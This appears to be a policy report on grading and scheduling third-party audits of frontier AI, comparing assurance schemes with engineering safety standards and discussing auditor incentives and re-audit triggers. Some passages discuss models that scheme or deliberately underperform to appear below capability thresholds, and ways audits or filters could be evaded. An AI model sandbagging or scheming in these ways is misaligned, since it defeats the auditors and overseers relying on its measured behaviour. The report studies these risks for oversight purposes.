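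Grade 1 means the assessors had inadequate access, while grades 2 to 4 rate the quality of the system. Including grade 1 is sensible because it stops a company from presenting an assessor's lack of evidence as good news. But grades 2 to 4 don't indicate how sure the assessors are. Two systems could both get grade 3, one after a week of interviews and the other after a year of testing.

Kim and colleagues piloted their method on two systems. The first tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The second was a tool that a public agency was testing to help allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They learned that the firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that it was technically feasible. A user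 of the housing tool said there was no way to get concrete information about its effects on people.

They also interviewed six experts, after giving each a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the method was sound and usable. But one said it suited general-purpose AI less well, and another couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

The pilots are reasonable evidence that structured interviews can reveal problems, but much weaker evidence for the grades. The team designed the scoring matrix partly from what it heard in the first pilot, so that pilot wasn't an independent test of the matrix. The team also didn't collect the data, performance records or documents needed to judge outcomes properly in either pilot. Neither system was a frontier model.

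### AEF-1, a baseline with no ladder

AEF-1 has no assurance levels. It is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group whose members test AI models from outside the companies that build them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes AEF-1's description of itself as a "standard and checklist" that evaluators can use to demonstrate "a baseline level of independence, access, and transparency".

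SecureBio, a forum member that tests models for biological risks, has described how it meets the standard. It says in its public reports whether a developer paid for the work, and refuses funding that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in those reports. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide unfavourable findings. If it thinks it had too little access to the model, it says so in its report.

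The access AEF-1 requires depends on what the evaluators are trying to find out. According to Charnock and colleagues, it calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Either a short black-box test of a narrow claim or a year of white-box research into a harder one could therefore meet the standard. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AEF-1 doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system, so meeting it would do little to support conclusions about a whole company, which AAL-2 and above are meant to support.

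In November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still cited Version 1 of AEF-1, updated on 4 December 2025. By then, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, had set out stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that frontier developers shouldn't own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and it asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. The letter is an appeal to companies, not a new version of the AEF-1 checklist. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported in September that outside evaluators still had no uniform rules.

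The sharpest criticism of AEF-1 concerns conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that an evaluator owned by a competitor of the company under test must disclose the ownership, but nothing expressly bars the competitor from controlling the evaluator. The forum could fix these gaps with a few more lines in the checklist. He also points out that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. This is harder to fix because disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, and it would affect an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit just as much.

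### One audit under five schemes

In a hypothetical audit, a non-profit spends 25 business days checking whether a new model can help with novel cyberattacks. The developer supplies everything on the AL2 list, and the team finds no sign of the capability. The team also reviews the design of the filter that blocks hacking requests and finds it sound. The team then tries 100 times to get past the filter and fails every time. The developer had set a threshold in advance that no more than 1% of attempts should succeed.

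In interviews, staff describe careful testing before release but admit that nobody monitors the model for misuse afterwards. The developer pays a flat fee, which the team discloses, and the team controls its own methods and report. One of the testers worked for the developer until four months ago.

| Scheme | What it grades | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL | Confidence in the audit's findings | AAL-1 | Five weeks is too short for AAL-2, which needs months |
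| Access levels | What evaluators could see and do | AL2 | Grey-box access for more than 20 business days |
| R-BED ladder | Evidence for one safeguard, the filter | L1 | 100 failed attempts only show a success rate below about 3% |
| Kim and colleagues | The AI system, if access is adequate | Grade 2 of 4 | Monitoring is Lagging |
| AEF-1 | The conditions the evaluators worked under | Probably met | Access fits the claim, and the team discloses the fee |

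A press release could describe this audit as having state-of-the-art access, and a critic could say that it gave limited assurance about a system that fails baseline expectations. Both would be right, because they are describing different things. The schemes differ most clearly in the time they require, since twenty business days are enough for AL2 but AAL-2 needs months. Readers who confuse the two labels would therefore overrate the audit.

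If the example had another 199 failed attempts, the filter would reach L2, and perhaps L3 if a paid outsider counts as independent, but no other result would change. If the developer set up proper monitoring, the system's overall grade could rise even though the auditors had done no better work. The grade from Kim and colleagues therefore isn't really an assurance level, despite their paper's title.

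The tester's previous job doesn't change any result in the table. If Bak-Coleman is right about the employment check, applying AEF-1 wouldn't reveal that job, and the access levels don't cover independence, so readers would have to learn about it from the full report.

### One grade or a profile of grades

A single grade is something a buyer can put into a contract and the public can remember, and it may also suit auditors. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and technology policy, reported one commenter's view that AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question because auditors could be liable for false assurance. The agency added that without agreed standards, an audit may have to weigh several factors, and that readers then need to know its scope and methods.

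A single grade can hide differences in what audits examine. Brundage and colleagues count the non-profit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The hypothetical cyber audit would also be AAL-1, although it mainly tested a model rather than reviewing the developer's own risk assessment.

When the weakest part sets the grade, the result depends on how many parts the scheme has. If a system has a 90% chance of meeting the baseline in each of seven independent stages, its chance of meeting all seven is about 48% (0.9⁷). If the same work were divided into three such stages, the chance would be about 73%. The rule also gives a company little credit for improving anything except its weakest part.

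The alternative is a profile, which reports each dimension separately. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works, proposes that auditors report six kinds of context: who they are, what they covered, their methods, their access to resources, the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. Readers would learn much more about the invented cyber audit from this context than from "AAL-1", perhaps including the tester's previous job.

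Profiles are harder to compare. If one audit had AL2 access and found the filter at L1, while another had AL1 access and found a similar filter at L3, neither audit would be better in every respect. Five dimensions with four levels each would allow 1,024 profiles. Companies could also advertise their best result and leave the rest in an appendix.

A profile can also miss failures that occur between a system's parts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits of how AI systems fit together and finds few measures aimed at the risks of combining components. It cites earlier research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. A useful profile would therefore need an entry for the system as a whole.

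Buyers could get most of the benefits of both if auditors published the profile and each buyer set a minimum for every dimension. An electricity grid operator might require AL2 access, L3 for every safeguard it relies on, and an auditor whom the developer doesn't pay. A firm that wants help with emails might accept AL1 and L2. Each buyer would get a yes-or-no answer, and a good result on one dimension couldn't make up for a failure on another. This would only work if different auditors gave the same evidence the same grades, and they could easily disagree about what terms such as "sufficient access" and "baseline expectations" mean.

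## How to write criteria that different auditors apply alike

Engineers in other fields have used graded criteria for decades, but they have defined the levels in different ways. Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products, sets out the evidence that evaluators must examine at each level. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, ties each level to how bad a failure would be. IEC 61508, a standard for the electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, ties each level to how often such a system may fail.

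### Evidence, severity and failure rates

Common Criteria has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, "functionally tested", evaluators check that the product behaves as its documents describe. From EAL2 they also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, and from EAL4 they examine source code. At EAL7, "formally verified design and tested", the developer supplies mathematical proofs about the design and the evaluators repeat all of the developer's tests.

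The developer states what the product claims to do in a separate document, the security target, and the assurance level doesn't determine those claims. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate, with one added requirement, for claims that assumed users were well managed and non-hostile. The evaluation was thorough, but the claims were of little use to anyone expecting an attack.

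A companion manual splits each requirement into small steps, and the evaluator records a verdict for each, so that different evaluators work alike. The manual also scores attacks by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment an attacker would need. A higher EAL requires the product to resist attacks with higher scores. AI auditors could score elicitation in a similar way, with points for days of work, the skill of the testers, access to the weights and computing budget. "Extensive" red-teaming at AAL-2 could then mean a minimum score.

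Even this much detail didn't fully solve the problem. In 2014 the countries that accept one another's certificates lowered the highest level they recognize automatically from EAL4 to EAL2, except where evaluators had used a shared profile for that type of product. The US scheme replaced general levels with such profiles, which spell out the tests for one type of product, such as a firewall. Evaluators seem to agree more easily on tests for firewalls than on what "methodically tested" means for products in general.

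Under DO-178C, engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed, and the answer determines how many objectives they must meet.

| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The levels differ in rigour by more than the difference in these totals. At level A, someone independent must check the work on 30 of the objectives, but at level D on only two. Tests at level A must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, while tests at level C only have to run every statement in the code.

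IEC 61508 has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), each with two target ranges for dangerous failures. One range applies to safety functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shut-off valve, and the other applies to functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Chance of failure each time the function is needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
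|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Testing alone can't confirm the strictest of these figures. To be 95% confident that a system has fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, engineers would need to test it for about 300 million hours, or some 34,000 years, without one. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate from data on the parts. For software, IEC 61508 lists the development and testing techniques that suit each level. Even the most numerical of the three schemes therefore relies on prescribed evidence for software.

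Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can sometimes justify a probability indirectly, by following a standard that defines it. Their examples include DO-178C, a safety standard that sets the rigour required for a given risk. IEC 61508 is a better fit for an argument about probabilities, because DO-178C rules out inferring a failure rate from a software level. No equivalent standard exists for frontier AI, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

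### A failure rate needs a bounded use

All three schemes assume that someone can say what the product is for. A shut-off valve has one function, and engineers can count how often it fails. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) define assurance as covering an AI system only "while operating within its defined scope". Most of them work for the US Department of Defense, which can set the scope of the systems it buys. The developer of a general-purpose model has much less control over scope, since customers may use the model to write poems, run a warehouse or look for flaws in a bank's software.

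Kapusta and colleagues also explain why failure rates are hard to measure even within a defined scope. Small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output. Testers can't try every case, and they usually have no theory that guarantees how the model will behave between the cases they tried. Very unlikely conditions may still matter. The paper's example is a self-driving car, which people would expect to avoid a collision even if a passenger jet landed on the road.

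A single safeguard is easier to grade this way. In the previous section's invented audit, all 100 attempts to get past a filter that blocks hacking requests failed, which put the filter's failure rate below about 3%, within the range for SIL 1. Reaching the edge of SIL 4 would take 29,956 failed attempts. But these figures are less reliable than those for a boiler valve, because attackers learn from their failures, while the pressure in a boiler doesn't depend on the valve's weak points.

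The SIL figures are also the wrong measure for an assurance level, because they describe how often the system fails. The AALs do not specify the equivalent for an audit, which would be its detection probability, the chance that the auditors find a serious problem if there is one.

Common Criteria is therefore the best model for defining the AALs, since it grades the evidence separately from the claim and doesn't need a failure rate. Frontier AI still lacks equivalents of its security target and evaluators' manual. DO-178C would help more with deciding which level to require. A grid operator could work out what would happen if a model gave its control room bad advice, and set the level accordingly. The model's developer can't do this for every customer, so it would have to assume something close to the worst plausible use. The SIL approach is best kept for individual safeguards in a deployment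 with clear limits.

### One AAL-2 requirement in three forms

At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to conduct "extensive, targeted red-teaming beyond standard probes". Two honest auditors could easily differ by months of work over what that means. For the claim that a model can't reliably help with novel cyberattacks, a standards body could make the requirement more precise in at least three ways:

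- As a fixed procedure: the auditors give the model fifty specified intrusion tasks, with ten attempts at each, a named set of tools and the safety filters off.
- As a fixed outcome: the auditors use methods that find a serious cyber capability at least 90% of the time when a model has one.
- As a moving standard: the auditors use elicitation at least as strong as the best method published three months before the audit began.

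The fixed procedure is the easiest to apply alike, because two competent teams would run the same tasks and should get similar scores. It also ages fastest, because its tools become outdated and its tasks may no longer bring out what newer models can do. A developer could game it by training a model to do badly on tasks of this type while leaving its wider hacking ability intact. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers promise not to look at, keep or train on the auditors' tests without permission, and that auditors plant marker text in the tests to reveal later whether a model was trained on them. These measures protect the specific tasks, but a developer could still guess their format.

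A criterion that fixes the outcome doesn't need rewriting when better tools appear, and it leaves auditors free to choose their methods. But it is hard to prove that they meet the criterion. Someone would have to prepare models with hidden cyber capabilities, mix them with harmless ones and see which the auditors found. To show a detection probability above 90% with 95% confidence, the auditors would need to find 29 hidden capabilities out of 29. If they missed one, they would need to find 45 out of 46. The trials might cost more than an AAL-2 audit, but many audits could share the expense because the trials test a method rather than a developer.

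Whoever prepares those models can game the result by hiding the capabilities where the auditors are known to look. The auditors would also need to raise few false alarms, or they could get a perfect score by calling every model dangerous. Even when the wording of the criterion still applies, the evidence goes out of date, because a method that works on this year's planted capabilities may miss those in a very different model next year.

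The moving standard stays current without being revised, but the same label then means different work in different years. A buyer comparing an AAL-2 report from 2026 with one from 2028 would have to find out what the best published method was at each date. Auditors will also disagree about which method is best, since one may work well on a certain model and another on a certain kind of task. An auditor in a hurry can choose the published method that takes the least work, or use a strong method with too little computing power. A developer that has privately found a better method has a reason not to publish it.

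A combination would probably work better than any of them alone. The standards body could define the level by the outcome, publish a dated procedure that it expects to achieve that outcome, and replace the procedure when a published method clearly does better. Auditors would then name the version in their reports, for example "AAL-2, 2026 procedure". This would also respond to Brundage and colleagues' warning that rigid standards encourage box-ticking and loose ones let developers shop around for a favorable opinion.

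They also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and to widen an audit when something looks wrong, which no fixed procedure can fully specify in advance. Pre-registration, a practice they take from science, is one way to allow this without letting auditors skew the results. Before testing, the auditors record the questions, the measures and what would count as success. They can still add tests later, but readers can see which ones came after the first results.

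Precise criteria don't help if they cover the wrong thing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. A cyber requirement that covered only a developer's public models would also be too narrow, and would encourage portfolio blindness.

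### Measuring whether auditors agree

Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Before adopting a criterion, a standards body could give the same file of transcripts, logs and interview notes to several teams that don't confer, then compare their conclusions.

The simple percentage of cases in which two auditors agree can be misleading. Suppose two auditors each pass 90% of the items they judge. Even if they judged at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

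κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these auditors agreed on 91% of items, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A criterion with a low kappa needs clearer wording or examples of borderline cases.

Auditors can agree and still be wrong, since a weak fixed procedure would produce the same wrong answer every time. A standards body would also need the trials with hidden capabilities to check that the answer they agree on is correct.

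### How much confidence a safety case should have to reach

At AAL-2, auditors check most or all parts of a developer's safety case. The simplest criterion would be a number, such as 95% confidence in the main claim. Barrett and colleagues agree that the required confidence should rise with the danger, and they see practical uses for a number, such as helping a developer judge when it has done enough work on a lower-risk system. A number is less useful for this with the most dangerous systems, because they may need the maximum effort anyway.

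Few people who work with safety cases trust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a complicated body of evidence to one reliable figure. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that proponents usually illustrated these methods with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods could give implausible results.

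Barrett and colleagues' example shows how much confidence in a claim can depend on the way probabilities are combined. Part of their cyber safety case is the claim that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. For illustration, they assign probabilities of 0.6 to detecting the attack in time, 0.9 to revising the safety case in time and 0.8 to shutting the model down in time. They also allow for doubts about the assumptions behind each step. Multiplying all the probabilities gives about 20% confidence in the claim. Subtracting every doubt from one gives a cautious lower limit of zero.

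A threshold would also give developers an incentive to leave out assumptions, because the confidence score falls as an argument grows. Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues used, lets assessors compensate by adjusting the figures by hand, but this relies on their judgement, so two auditors could make different adjustments. The method's creators recommend using the numbers mainly for comparisons, such as finding which part of an argument most needs work.

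One partial remedy is to have language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried this and think it deserves more study, because other people can rerun the panel and read its reasoning. Sharing a panel would probably make auditors' figures more alike, but not necessarily more accurate, since they would all inherit its mistakes.

Other researchers object to fixed criteria for safety cases altogether. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise an earlier proposal to turn the arguments in AI safety cases into hard standards. In Britain, they explain, regulation that uses safety cases sets goals and leaves each company to argue how it has met them. The company starts the case early in development and keeps revising it until it retires the system. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe, for example, depends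 on many years of engineering decisions as well as tests before release. Fixed templates could encourage what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the documents are in order but nobody has used them to make the system safer.

This is a good reason not to standardise what a safety case has to argue, but auditors can still have fixed rules for how they examine one. In Assurance 2.0, for example, reviewers record every serious doubt they find, and the claim counts as unsupported until someone has answered each doubt with evidence, changed the system or argument to deal with it, or openly accepted the remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues also want some reviewers to come from outside the company, with the explicit job of looking for flaws. Two auditors could easily agree on whether a developer had answered every listed doubt, but they would still differ in how many doubts they thought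 of, which depends on their skill.

### When developers choose and pay their auditors

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that auditors won't want to apply the criteria properly if developers can take their business elsewhere. He is responding to a plan from Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, in which the government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Developers that joined would get some protection from lawsuits. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes a marketplace that would reward assurance providers for rigour and for improving their methods.

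Scholl's main comparison is with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid rating agencies to grade the bundles. If someone at an agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, as Fathom's organisations would. But the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers at once.

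Scholl finds mixed evidence in accountancy. Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after it failed to stop the fraud at Enron, the US energy company. But the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Scholl accepts that buyers often want strict checks, as anyone buying a building would, but he thinks some buyers of AI will care less because much of the harm could fall on other people.

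The comparison with rating agencies is strong for AAL-1 and AAL-2, where the developer may choose and pay the auditor. AI auditors might even face less market pressure than the agencies did, because bad loans eventually default, while a dangerous capability that an auditor missed could go unnoticed for years if nobody misused it. Clear criteria would reduce the room for leniency but not eliminate it, because an auditor could still use the required tools half-heartedly or leave a doubt off the list.

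The usual reply is that somebody should check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit oversight body whose standards would need government approval. It would inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their credentials, and might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. To make the body harder to capture, several governments would appoint its board, and many members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

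Whether this would deter leniency depends on how often the body checks audits and how heavily it can penalise auditors. Suppose a lenient auditor wins a $1 million AAL-2 contract that it would otherwise have lost, and the body repeats one audit in twenty. If the whole fee counts as the auditor's gain, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh it, even if every repeat exposed the leniency. That is about 27 times what FTX's accountants paid. Losing its licence could cost an auditor that much, but with so few AI auditors available, governments may be as reluctant to close one as they have been to close accounting firms.

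Accreditation addresses the separate risk that some auditors may not be competent. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with specialist endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. People without the basic qualification could still do limited technical work under a qualified lead. The NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* reports that many commenters wanted AI assurance to become more of a profession, and it recommends more investment in training because qualified people are scarce.

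Accreditation institutions are starting to appear. The IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, has joined an AI consortium founded by the UK's national accreditation service and a trade association for testing and certification firms. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California had passed one law setting standards for verification organisations and another creating a register of evaluators. A group of experts was due to advise the governor in November 2026 on whether to define an adequate AI audit. These steps alone don't resolve Scholl's concern, because an accredited auditor can still fear losing a client.

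A more direct way to address that fear is to change how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, all paying equal fees, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. Because there are few such developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take other kinds of clients.

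Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes paying for assessments from an independently run fund. Assessors would need a track record in red-teaming and good security of their own, and would work from a list of approved methods that could be updated as the technology changed. The fund would make assessors less dependent on any one developer. But developers could still pick the most lenient assessor if they were allowed to choose among those approved.

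The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would also take away that choice. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign one to each audit, and finance the system with fees from companies that opt in. A developer couldn't replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, and the auditor wouldn't need to please the developer to get more work.

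Scholl discusses a similar remedy for credit ratings, random assignment, and objects that it removes the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve. The objection is fair if every accredited auditor gets an equal share of the work regardless of quality. But a clearinghouse could give more audits to teams that found more hidden capabilities in trials, or whose conclusions held up when others repeated their work. Auditors would then compete on detection instead of price and convenience.

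The opt-in fee is a more serious weakness, because the developers with most to hide could stay out. Government buyers could partly fix this by accepting only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned. The proposal also depends on a federal body, and the Federation of American Scientists itself argues that Supreme Court decisions are making US agencies less independent. If one office assigned every auditor, a government that wanted a favourable result could concentrate its pressure on that office.

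## Which changes call for a new audit

Suppose that in the two months after the March audit of the cyberattack claim, the developer trains the same model further, rewrites its system prompt and connects it to a tool that runs code. Some of the auditor's findings probably still hold and others don't. A change is material if it is large enough that nobody should rely on an earlier finding without new work. Developers and auditors will spend their time re-testing after trivial edits, such as spelling corrections, if the threshold is too low, and customers will rely on outdated findings if it is too high.

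### What can change, and which findings it affects

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) groups changes by whether they affect the model, the system around it, the safeguards or the organisation. CERRE is a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The table below divides the first three groups more finely and adds changes in the product's users and in the threats it faces.

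| What changes | Example | Findings most in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new model replaces the old one | Almost everything about what the model can do and how it behaves |
| Post-training (training after the main run) | The developer trains the same model further on programming tasks | Capabilities, refusals and signs of sandbagging |
| System prompt | The developer deletes an instruction to refuse certain requests | How the product behaves by default |
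| Filters | The developer lets more security questions through | How well the safeguards stop misuse |
| Tools | The model can now run code or send emails | What the system can do, and how much harm a mistake can cause |
| Memory | The model keeps notes from one session to the next | Anything the auditors learned only from short, separate sessions |
| Routing | Some requests go to a cheaper model | Which model the findings describe |
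| Users | A hospital adopts a product that auditors tested for office work | How likely harm is, and how serious |
| Threats | Someone publishes a new way past the filters | How well the safeguards resist attack |

A change can invalidate some audit findings without affecting others. If the developer relaxes the filter that blocks hacking requests, the auditor's tests of the filter no longer apply, but its tests of the model with the filter off are still valid. New weights put nearly every finding about the model in doubt, though a finding about how managers approve releases may well still hold. Organisational changes matter more to that finding, such as a new team taking over misuse monitoring.

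Changes in use are easy to overlook because the code can stay the same. CERRE imagines a retailer that buys an AI tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then starts using the same tool for every job it advertises. The tool's original assessment didn't cover those other jobs.

An update to another product can also change how a system behaves. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and a second to monitor their vital signs afterwards. The monitoring system raises the alarm sooner for patients with high risk scores. When the vendor of the risk score recalibrates it on newer patients, the scores become more accurate but also shift, so the monitoring system may perform worse even though its own vendor has changed nothing. An auditor who had approved the monitoring system would therefore need to know about the other vendor's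 update.

### Calendar rules and the DeepMind safety case

The simplest rule is to repeat the audit at fixed intervals, regardless of what has changed. The developer can't avoid it by arguing that its latest update was trivial, and everyone can plan for it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a yearly or half-yearly audit for things that change slowly, such as governance, safety culture and security. They would review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for the settings that change fastest.

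Under a fixed audit schedule, a material change does not trigger a new audit. If such a change is equally likely on any day of the year, yearly audits will leave it unexamined for six months on average.

Google DeepMind has used a form of calendar rule. It sets alert thresholds somewhat below the levels of capability it considers dangerous. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't reach the dangerous level. This assumption depends on the gap between the two levels being wide enough to cover any capability gained between rounds.

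The company also put a time limit on a safety case it published in 2025, in which it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). According to the case, such scheming would require both great stealth and some situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what the model is and the situation it is in. Tests suggested that the model fell short. The argument was meant to hold for "immediate successors" within four months.

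Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found the four-month limit informal and not tied to anything measurable. More fundamentally, they objected that developers want their models to have many of the abilities that the safety case relies on them lacking. Situational awareness makes a model more useful as an agent, stealth draws on creativity and planning, and deception draws on an understanding of other minds that also helps in ordinary conversation. A developer that succeeds in making its models more useful will therefore undermine the case, and the four-month limit doesn't show how soon this will happen.

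Under one proposal, a safety case would state which observations would invalidate it and which model versions, deployment settings and capabilities it covers. It would also list the events that require a new review, such as a model update, a jump in test results, wider deployment or new intelligence about threats. Other safety-critical industries keep their safety cases up to date for as long as the system operates.

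The review also shows how little time four months leaves for reviewing a case. Six people spent about one day a week on it for three months, so even if they had started on the day the case appeared, they would have finished only a month before the limit. The review came out in April 2026, eleven months after DeepMind published the case in May 2025. The reviewers had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. A rough time limit is easier to excuse in research, but a company that relied on such a case for a release would need a better limit.

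### Training compute

Anthropic's older safety policy called for a new assessment after six months, or when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. Effective compute also counts gains from more efficient training methods. Anthropic dropped this requirement in February 2026, when it replaced the policy with one built on documents it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

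Compute rules let developers book auditors early, because developers know before training starts roughly how much computing power a model will need. Auditors can also check the compute figure against records without having to agree on what counts as dangerous.

But the figure is a poor guide to many of the changes in the table. A short period of post-training can teach a model to use hacking tools well while adding very little to its total compute. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can transfer much of the larger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute. Adding tools, memory or a new system prompt requires no training at all. A compute rule can also trigger an unnecessary audit, because a much larger training run sometimes produces only a slightly better model.

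### How long a capability margin lasts

A more direct rule is to measure the dangerous capability and repeat the audit when it gets close to a threshold. If the capability doubles at a steady rate, the time left is easy to calculate:

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current score)

A model that scores a quarter of the threshold is two doublings away from it, since log₂(4) = 2. How long that takes depends on the doubling time, and published estimates vary a lot. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated that work and gave 89 days for the period since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimated roughly four months.

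| Doubling time | Source | How long a factor of 4 lasts | Factor needed to last a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues | 414 days | 3.4 |
| About 4 months | Anthropic | About 8 months | 8 |
| 89 days | METR | 178 days | 17 |

At the slowest rate, a yearly audit would be enough for this model. At the fastest, the margin would be gone in 178 days, and if the auditors measured the model at the start of a three-month AAL-2 audit, about half of that time would have passed before they reported. If the auditors also failed to bring out half of what the model could do, the true margin was only one doubling to begin with.

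The decline is less smooth than these figures suggest. The doubling times are averages over many releases, but each developer's customers get improvements in steps. At 89 days per doubling, a developer that releases a new model every six months would improve by a factor of about 4.1 each time (2^(182/89)). It could use up the whole margin in one release and still be on trend. If the release also brought a new training method or better tools, it might be well ahead of trend. The date in the table is only useful for planning, and the developer still has to measure each new model before release.

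The calculation also assumes that the dangerous capability grows as fast as general ability, but it may grow faster or slower. Over the four months DeepMind set as its limit, general ability would grow by a factor of 1.5 at the slowest of these rates and 2.6 at the fastest. But whether the limit was reasonable depends on how far below the threshold Gemini was and how fast stealth improves, and there is no established trend for stealth.

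Even with a reliable trend, a capability rule only covers what the test measures. It won't detect a weaker filter if the auditors test with filters off, and a model that deliberately underperforms could appear to be well below the capability threshold when it has already reached it.

### Configuration changes and what the first assessment foresaw

The strictest rule would invalidate a finding whenever the developer changed anything in the audited configuration. It would cover most of the changes in the table, but developers adjust their products so often that auditors would never finish. Regulators and standards bodies in other fields use narrower rules that depend on whether anyone foresaw the change or whether it affects what was assessed.

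The EU AI Act takes this approach for the systems it classes as high-risk, including tools that screen job applicants. Such a system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limits that term to changes "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". CERRE explains that the change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

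The European Commission's page on *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that could matter. The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, whereas the article covers only changes that do affect it. This difference matters because a developer often can't tell whether an update has affected compliance until it has tested the new version. The recital's wording is safer but would lead to many more assessments.

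Foreseen changes don't call for a new audit, so a company can reduce its later work by describing them broadly at the start. CERRE calls this a strategic choice. For systems that keep learning after release, the company must define and document the permitted changes in advance, and the system must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

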